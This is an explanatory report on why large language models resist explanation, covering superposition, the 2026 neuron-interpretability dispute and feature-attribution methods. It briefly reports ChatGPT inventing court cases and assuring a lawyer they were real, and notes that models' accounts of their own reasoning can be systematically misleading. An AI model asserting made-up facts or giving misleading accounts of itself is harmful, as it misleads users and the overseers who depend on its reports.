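# Why large language models were hard to explain in 2023, and the remedies tried

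## What is a large language model, and what was wrong with it in 2023?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. The best-known LLM product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude followed in the spring of 2023, and by that summer people were using these systems to draft letters, write code and, in one notorious case, research a court filing. The engineers who made the models could write down every step of the arithmetic inside them, but couldn't explain in any detail why it produced one answer and not another.

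### From a prompt to the next word

Stephen Wolfram (2023), a physicist and software entrepreneur, explained ChatGPT using the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". Before the model processes this text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. Common words tend to be one token each, while rare words are split into several. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, a survey by Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), describes a common way to build the vocabulary of tokens, which is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry.

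The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, after computing how much to take from each of them. The list for the final "to" in Wolfram's sentence can therefore carry information about "AI" and "ability" as well. Each of the layer's neurons then multiplies the numbers in a token's list by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum to get one value for that token. The values that a model computes for a particular text are called its activations. The weights are its parameters, which are set in training and stay the same whatever the text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters.

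After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. The formula gives a list of possible next tokens ranked by probability. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If "learn" has a probability of 5 per cent, the program picks it about one time in twenty. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for each further token. It does not look anything up or check statements against a record during this process.

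The parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter to make that token a little more probable. Meta's LLaMA 2, released in July 2023, was pre-trained on two trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but follows instructions badly, because ordinary text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a good response. Instruction tuning trains the model on such examples, written or approved by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank different answers to the same prompt, a separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings as a score, and the developers adjust the LLM to produce higher-scoring answers.

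OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggests that these later stages change a model's behavior more than its knowledge. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Before the later training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer generally matched the chance that the answer was right, but afterwards the match was noticeably poorer.

### The complaints

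Kaddour and colleagues listed sixteen unsolved challenges in July 2023. Many, such as the cost of training and slow replies, mainly trouble engineers. Three headings cover complaints that any user would recognise: hallucinations, outdated knowledge, and tasks that bigger models do not seem to solve, including multi-step problems. Missing sources and missing explanations have no headings of their own. Instead, the survey treats document retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, and research into models' internals as part of the work on misbehaviour.

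Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Judge Kevin Castel recounts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist.

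The fake cases were detailed. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" had a docket number, a panel of real judges and citations to other decisions, several of them also fictitious. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but went on to discuss an Anish Varghese who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cited itself as precedent. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, it replied that the case was real and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they stood by the cases after the court questioned them. The published report of the ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), gives the sanction as $5,000.

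A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. One lawsuit cannot show how common hallucinations were, but the companies did not dispute the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on deliberately difficult in-house factuality tests, but still warned that the model invented facts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a television interview, reported by Fortune (2023), that nobody in the field had solved the problem and that every model had it.

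A model's knowledge also went out of date. Most of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021, and OpenAI published its report on the model in March 2023. Rishi Sunak became British prime minister thirteen months after the cut-off, so a user who asked GPT-4 by itself who held the office had no good reason to trust the answer. Retraining on newer text was expensive. Editing one fact inside the parameters was cheaper, but Kaddour and colleagues cite work in which such edits created unintended associations with other facts.

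Failures at arithmetic were stranger, since computers are good at it. *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, a preprint of August 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably add or multiply. The paper acknowledges that a rerun might give a different reply, but describes the errors as persistent. Long multiplication of 347 × 286 needs three partial products, 2,082, 2,776 and 694, which are then shifted and added to make 99,242. Writing 2,786 for the second product changes the total to 99,342, which looks just as plausible.

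*Faith and Fate* (2023) proves this for a model that has some fixed chance, however small, of getting each partial product wrong, and then does the final addition perfectly. As the second number gets longer, the chance of a wrong total approaches 100 per cent. Two errors can cancel out, but the proof sets an upper limit on the chance of that, and the limit falls tenfold with every extra digit. With a 2 per cent error rate on independent steps, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 82 per cent, and for fifty steps it is about 36 per cent. The proof depends on the error rate staying fixed, so a model that improves on single steps, or hands them to a calculator, can delay the failure or avoid it altogether.

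The same unevenness showed up in exams. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 would place around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, but between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. A person who did that well on the bar exam would rarely do that badly on the AMC 10, so users could not assume that good answers in one area meant GPT-4 would be reliable in another.

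Schwartz's first exchange with ChatGPT illustrates the complaint about sources. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on Mata's claim. ChatGPT asserted that it had but cited no case, so a reader had nothing to check. When Schwartz asked for cases, it made them up. Pre-training blends every document into the same set of parameters without recording where a statement came from. The developers could not always identify the source either, because the datasets had grown too large for anyone to read. Kaddour and colleagues write that many people who train models have only a vague idea of what is in their data.

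The rest of this report is about the last complaint. Castel's order goes through the faults of "Varghese" almost line by line, but nobody could explain why ChatGPT had put together that name, those judges and that docket number. In the interview that Fortune covered, Pichai called this aspect of the technology a "black box" and said of a chatbot's reply that "you can't quite tell why it said this". One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model is thought to store more features of text than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

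Secrecy made the models even harder for outsiders to explain. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the layered design described above, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with RLHF. It withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety, though it promised to share further details with some third parties. In 2025, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* still listed the training data and structural details as undisclosed. But publishing these details would not have settled why the model answered as it did, since the engineers Pichai was talking about worked at Google and had access to its models' parameters.

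### What counts as an explanation

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the standard survey of that year's methods, defines explaining a model as presenting its behaviour in terms people can understand. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as why "learn" came after Wolfram's unfinished sentence. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as what it has learned about grammar and where that knowledge is stored.

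The survey by Zhao and colleagues sorts explanation methods by how people use the model. Models of up to about a billion parameters usually got extra training on one narrow task, such as telling favourable reviews from hostile ones. For these, the survey divides local explanations into four groups. Feature attribution scores each word of the input by its contribution to the output. Attention-based methods use the weights that the attention layers assign. Example-based methods alter the input to see how the output changes, and natural-language explanations give reasons in sentences. People steer larger models with prompts, and the survey separates these into base models and the "assistant" models that instruction tuning and RLHF produce. Researchers want to know how a prompt draws on a base model's knowledge from pre-training, and how an assistant model came to hold a conversation. More methods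 existed for the smaller models. Zhao and colleagues warn that the established attribution methods could need a great deal of computing power for models with billions of parameters, which were the ones the public used.

An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge would be better off without it.

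Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing from them about how the model reached its decision. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly does not work either, since anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

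Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, relying on three assumptions. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning is similar, and the third is that each part of an input contributes independently. Under these assumptions, a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable, because an explanation loses something by simplifying, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, with different tests capturing different things and results varying between tasks and models.

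How much faithfulness matters depends on who wants the explanation. A user wants to know whether to rely on an answer, without having to learn any mathematics. A developer wants to find and fix faults, and to compare one version of a model with the next. Zhao and colleagues discuss both. Auditors, people outside the company who must judge whether a system is fit for use or what went wrong, get less attention. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) comes closest to addressing their needs, listing checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuasion among the purposes of explanation. Persuasion is the only one of these that an unfaithful explanation serves well, and the one an auditor should want least. Auditors also need the model to stay the same, but a company that serves its model over the internet can change it without telling anyone.

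Researchers in 2023 tried three kinds of remedy, each for a different problem. Some tried to explain the models by working out from inputs, outputs or internals what had produced an answer. Others tried to improve the models so that they gave fewer wrong answers. A third group connected models to documents and tools, so that a model could draw on a text that the reader could open, or use a calculator for arithmetic. Even a completely faithful explanation of why ChatGPT produced "Varghese" would not have given Schwartz a real precedent. Searching a real legal database would have exposed the case as fake, but would not have explained how ChatGPT produced it. A more accurate model might have told Schwartz that no such case existed, but he would still have had to trust that answer.

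## Why do large language models resist explanation?

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) stated that no technique available in early 2023 could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an answer. Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, believed the views collected in the paper were fairly common among the people building the models. Researchers had some coarse tools for testing whether a model represented a few particular kinds of information, such as which colours look alike to people. But they couldn't work out why a model had produced a fake case like "Varghese".

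Researchers can do somewhat more now than in 2023. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how a team at Anthropic inspected Claude in 2025 while it completed a rhyming couplet. Claude's activations already represented words that rhyme with "grab it" before it began the line that would end in "rabbit". But this finding covers only one line of one poem, which is far from explaining any answer on demand. Several obstacles remain, some much more serious than others.

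### Nobody wrote the program

When a bank's software refuses a loan, a programmer can find the line of source code responsible. An LLM's output can't be traced to a line of code in this way, because its developers wrote the training procedure and the arithmetic of the layers, but training set the parameters. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay, compares neural networks to plants, which people grow, rather than to bridges, which people build.

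Developers often don't know what their models can do. They can forecast how well a new model will predict text overall, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 using small models that together took about 0.1 per cent of the final model's resources. They can't forecast particular skills in the same way, so Bowman describes a company that pays for a bigger model as "buying a mystery box". According to him, researchers seem to have found out only after training GPT-3 that it could learn a new task from a handful of examples. They discovered several months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

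All this explains why LLMs come without documentation, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody could ever write it, because learned behaviour can still be orderly. Bowman cites models that learned a board game only from lists of moves, yet developed an internal representation of the board's state. Nobody programmed that representation, but researchers were able to find it. *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar point about steam engines, which people ran for a long time before thermodynamics explained them.

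### Too many numbers to read

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Reading one every second, without sleeping, would take about 5,500 years. Bowman considers explaining such models "deeply difficult" because a model has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times while processing a single text, so any precise explanation would be too complex for a person to understand.

Size can't be the only reason, though, because much smaller models were also hard to explain. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7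 per cent.

People also routinely explain enormous systems by summarising them. A physicist can say why a kettle boils without following a single molecule, because temperature and pressure summarise what the molecules are doing. Bowman's argument rules out a precise account of everything in an LLM, but it still allows a summary if the model has parts with stable meanings. Neurons were the obvious candidates for such parts.

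### More features than neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google had built in 2014. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The simplest method of explanation, seeing which neurons are active and looking up what they stand for, doesn't work for polysemantic neurons. For example, an observer can't tell from this neuron's activity alone whether the image contains a cat.

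*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the most influential explanation of why training produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a property that a model represents internally, such as "this is about dogs". According to the superposition hypothesis, there are far more useful features than neurons, so the model stores each feature as a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

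A tiny example shows how it works. Suppose that a model has two neurons and five features to store. Two neurons give a flat plane, with the first neuron's activation measured across and the second's measured up. The five features can point out from the centre like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. To read off how active a feature is, the model measures how far the current activations extend in that feature's direction. With $x_i$ for the true strength of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ for its angle, the reading for feature $j$ is

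$r_j = \sum_i x_i \cos(\theta_j - \theta_i)$

The table gives the readings when one or two features are active at strength 1.

| Feature | Angle | Dog alone | Dog and heart | Dog and apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| Apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| Violin | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.62 |
| Tax | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

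When only "dog" is present, its two neighbours on the wheel also get a reading of 0.31. The model can remove these false readings with a threshold, subtracting 0.31 from every reading and counting any feature at zero or below as absent. Only "dog" remains, so two neurons have handled five features without a mistake.

The model makes an error when "dog" and "heart" are active together. They are 144 degrees apart, so they largely cancel each other and each reads only 0.19, which is below the threshold. "Apple" lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, and reads 0.62. The threshold therefore removes the two features that are present and keeps one that is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces the idea with the same confusion of dogs, hearts and apples. Neighbouring features don't cause this error. When "dog" and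 "apple" are active together, both read 1.31 and all the others are negative. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, and the other five produce errors.

This arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, at least one of the five is active on about 4.9 per cent of tokens, and two or more are active together on about 0.1 per cent. The model can then use five features instead of two, with only occasional errors. If each feature were active half the time, more than one would be active on 81 per cent of tokens, and most readings would be unreliable. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in the small networks they trained, which dropped the surplus features when features were often active and kept them when features were rare. Most features of text are rare; few sentences mention violins,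 for example, and fewer mention both violins and tax.

The two neurons in the example are both polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "tax", and −0.81 for "heart" and "violin". Superposition always makes some neurons polysemantic, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A model with two neurons and only two features could put the features at 45 and 135 degrees, and both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that people often miss this distinction.

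For several years, most researchers thought superposition was the main reason large language models were hard to explain. If so, studying neurons directly was pointless, and it made sense to first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features.

### The cat, the car and the letter V

Cammarata, one of the people who found the cat-and-car neuron, now says that he misread it. He has since moved from OpenAI to the start-up Goodfire, and on 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car have in common. The new description makes different predictions from the old one. The neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according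 to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in a similar way, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect others, each related to the last. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

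He also has a more ordinary explanation for why InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. He blames faults in the network's design, which made the late layers overflow, and weak tools for looking at them. In versions with the same size and training data but later improvements to the design, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, reported that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, according to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, and the audit counts the two ends separately. A neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when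 negative would therefore count as two poles with one job each. So even if every pole's job is real, the 90 per cent figure does not mean that 90 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

Press reports compare the 90 per cent figure with the 1.7 per cent of 2023, but thezvi rightly objects that the two are not like for like, since both the models and the tests differ. Cammarata's rereading of GPT-2 XL gives a better comparison because it covers the same network as the 2023 figure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. A sample that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise, but better tools or a looser definition of "one main meaning" could.

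IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This matters because a description that covers only a neuron's main job is easier to write but less useful to anyone who has to rely on it. Somebody who knew only that the "iy" neuron detects "iy", for example, would fail to predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

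Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Two other critics were blunter in a 19 October *MIT Technology Review* report, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The most vocal praise came from people at OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

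Cammarata has qualified his claims. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken them too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the feature underlying both, which is a more modest claim than saying the neuron was never about cats and cars.

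The technical paper he promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), was also published, on 10 November. It describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To address objections like Nanda's, Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions, for instance by using a description to simulate when the neuron will fire. They also sort what each neuron does into "modes", and some neurons have several. One neuron for "Colorado" has a rare second mode for "Tornado", which may be less odd than it looks because the words share an ending. The paper partly answers Potts's complaint, since it offers much more than a hunch. But Goodfire published it, Cammarata is a co-author, and outsiders have had little time to check it.

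Researchers elsewhere had already begun to return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first posted nine months before Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from a sparse autoencoder. This means, roughly, that explaining a model's behaviour need not involve more neurons than features. *NeuronScope* (2026), from the same month, still assumes that a neuron has several meanings. Its software sorts the texts that activate a neuron into clusters, and one neuron can have a cluster for causation and another for prepositions.

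These results conflict less than they seem to. *NeuronScope* looks at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output once it is active. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is active for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

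Polysemanticity therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2023, at least for anyone who wants a rough label for most of a model's neurons. Superposition, however, would remain even if the neurons were readable. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to lists of only 1,600 numbers, one list for each token. If every neuron meant something different, their directions in those lists would have to overlap, as the five features on the wheel did.

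Even a label for every neuron would not explain a model's answer. In Nanda's far-fetched example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and labels for single neurons don't describe what any of the pairs do. This may be why Cammarata is so cheerful and Hilton so gloomy about the same models, since Cammarata is counting the parts that have a description while Hilton is asking how much of the model people understand.

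Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where every solved clue restricts the answers around it. He also thinks that larger models help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. If he is right, size becomes less of an obstacle as the work goes on. He also suggests that studying a network's own parts might be most of what researchers need, though he calls this highly speculative, which seems fair.

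### Parts that stand in for each other

The standard way to find out what a part of a model does is to switch it off and see what changes. This works badly when several parts do the same job. Suppose three groups of neurons each add 2 to the score of the token "Paris", and the best rival token has a score of 3. With all three working, "Paris" wins 6 to 3. If any one group is switched off, it still wins 4 to 3. An experimenter who tested the groups one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although with any two off, "Paris" loses 2 to 3 and the model gets the answer wrong.

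Testing combinations of parts solves this in principle, but the number of combinations doubles with every part added, so even 20 suspect parts give more than a million. Researchers have to guess which combinations are worth trying, and if they guess wrong, a part that matters can appear to do nothing.

Shone and Dunlap ran into this problem when they studied how a model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, however, so the knowledge was spread out but still readable. This is encouraging, though recalling a fact is among the simpler things a model does. Redundancy makes experiments take more work and makes their results easy to misread, but an explanation is still possible. Redundancy would matter much less if researchers could tell when they had found all the parts.

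### No answer key

No design document shows how an LLM reaches its answers, so researchers cannot look up whether a proposed explanation is correct. For this reason, the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg examined of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning all rest on assumptions. Asking the model does not solve this problem because, as Bowman points out, the explanations that models write about themselves can be systematically misleading.

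The most serious obstacle is that an explanation can seem right and still mislead, which affects every method, including those that seem to work. Bowman notes that techniques that first appeared to give insight into an LLM often proved severely misleading. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset used to study it. A program had already described their own "John" neuron, based on the texts that activate it, without mentioning John. That description may have been accurate about when the neuron fires, but it didn't explain what the neuron does.

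The V-shaped neuron perhaps illustrates the problem better than Cammarata intended. For six years the textbook description was "cats and cars", which fitted the grid of images that everybody looked at, but "V shape" fits those images too. Evidence from outside the grid, such as the pool tables, distinguishes the two descriptions. Head Topics reports that Cammarata needed about five seconds to see the pattern, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. A third description could fit better still, and no document exists that would settle which one is right.

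Other sciences test explanations without knowing the correct one in advance, by making predictions that could fail and checking them. Researchers can do this more easily with LLMs than biologists can with brains, because they can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. They can also build small networks with a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it, although success on a small network doesn't guarantee success on a large one. An explanation that consistently predicts what happens on new texts, and what happens when someone alters the parts it names, deserves more trust than one that only fits the examples it came from, though how much trust is enough depends on the stakes.

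### Closed models

Outsiders often couldn't run these experiments, because someone who reaches a model only through a chat window can't record its activations or switch off its neurons. The studies above therefore use GPT-2 XL, Llama and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. Bowman writes that by 2023 companies had generally stopped disclosing how they trained their newest LLMs. Even developers who publish a model's parameters usually don't publish its training data, so researchers may be unable to check what the model learned from.

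Secrecy is a barrier for auditors and courts, but large language models would still be hard to explain if companies lifted it. Researchers have had all of GPT-2 XL's parameters since 2019 and still disagree about what its neurons mean.

### Does an explanation have to be a set of rules?

In March 2026, Cheng argued that LLMs can be explained only up to a point, because their valuable capabilities are the ones that no set of readable rules can capture. The history of expert systems lends this some support. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and turned their answers into hundreds of "if this, then that" rules. Anyone could read the rules, and some of the systems worked well within a narrow field, but none came close to holding an ordinary conversation or summarising an arbitrary document. If readable rules were enough for those tasks, one might expect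 somebody to have written them instead of paying to train an LLM.

But the failure of those programmers shows only that people could not produce the rules by asking experts. Experts can't put everything they know into words, and training can pick up regularities that nobody has stated. The dispute over neurons is about a separate question, whether people could read those regularities once they had found them.

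The argument also depends on what "readable" means. An LLM's parameters, together with the arithmetic of its layers, already form a complete set of rules for computing its outputs. People can't read them because there are too many and the individual numbers mean nothing on their own. Suppose Cammarata's programme succeeded completely and gave every neuron in GPT-2 XL a clear one-sentence description. At one a minute, forty hours a week, a person would need about two and a half years to read them all and would not have the whole list in mind at the end, so the set as a whole would still be unreadable. Cheng's claim may well be true of the whole set, but it doesn't follow that the individual parts must stay obscure.

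Short rules can also express some valuable capabilities, such as long multiplication, whose rules fit on a page. LLMs in 2023 were bad at it, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were useful only for what rules can't express.

More importantly, most people who ask for an explanation want to know about one answer, not a set of rules that could replace the model. An error in a long multiplication can be explained by pointing to the partial product that contains the mistake. A doctor can tell a patient that she fainted because she stood up too quickly, without explaining the rest of human physiology. Bowman's point about complexity, like Cheng's, applies only to a full account of the model.

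Cheng's argument is strongest when someone needs a guarantee. Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their account is complete. An auditor who must certify that a model will never behave in a certain way needs that guarantee, and explanations of a thousand harmless answers do not provide it. A lawyer with one doubtful citation needs much less. Knowing which words in his prompt, or which documents in the training data, led the model to produce the citation would help him a lot.

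## Can an answer be traced to words in the prompt or documents in the training data?

Feature attribution, which scores the words of an input by their contribution to the output, is older than ChatGPT. Researchers developed most of its methods for classifiers, models that choose one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The methods define contribution differently, so two of them can give the same word scores with opposite signs.

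### Removing words

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word and runs the model again. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.9 with only "good", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.5 with neither word. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets a score of −0.3. Deleting "not" raises it to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.8. The scores add up to −1.1, although the two words together lowered the probability by only 0.4, because leave-one-out counts the effect of the combination twice, once for each word.

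Deleting words from a prompt can miss an effect, as can switching off neurons one group at a time. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either word may barely change the model's output. Deletion also produces text that nobody would write, and models can behave oddly on such text. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut a question down until it was nonsense, and the model's confidence in its original answer rose.

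### Gradients

Using gradients doesn't require deleting words from the prompt. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the numbers that represent a word changes very slightly. This works badly when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else.

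Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ and averages the gradients along a straight line to the real input $x$:

$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ is one of the input numbers, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues needed only 20 to 300 calls to the network for each explanation.

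The baseline is a weak point, especially for text. A black image is a fairly natural way to represent the absence of input for a picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each word's numbers with zeros, but the zeros don't correspond to any actual word, and neither do most of the points on the line between the baseline and the input. Zhao and colleagues write that it remains unclear how to choose a good baseline.

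Mathematical proofs do not settle this question. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had found counterexamples to the original claims, and offers new proofs from different assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof still fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

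### Sharing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used them to explain models, under the name SHAP. For text, the players are the words. The method adds them in every possible order, records how much each word changes the output when it arrives, and takes the average. "Not good" has two orders:

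| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" first | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| "Not" first | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.05 | −0.45 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to −0.4, the actual change. For $n$ words, with $v(S)$ as the output when the model sees only the words in the set $S$, the value of word $i$ is

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \, [v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$

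where $N$ is the set of all the words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

The value of 0.05 makes "good" look almost irrelevant, although the word raises the probability by 0.4 without "not" and lowers it by 0.3 with "not". Two unrelated words would get the same values if one always added 0.05 and the other always subtracted 0.45, so someone who saw only the values could not tell that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

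Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If both inputs start at zero and rise to 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

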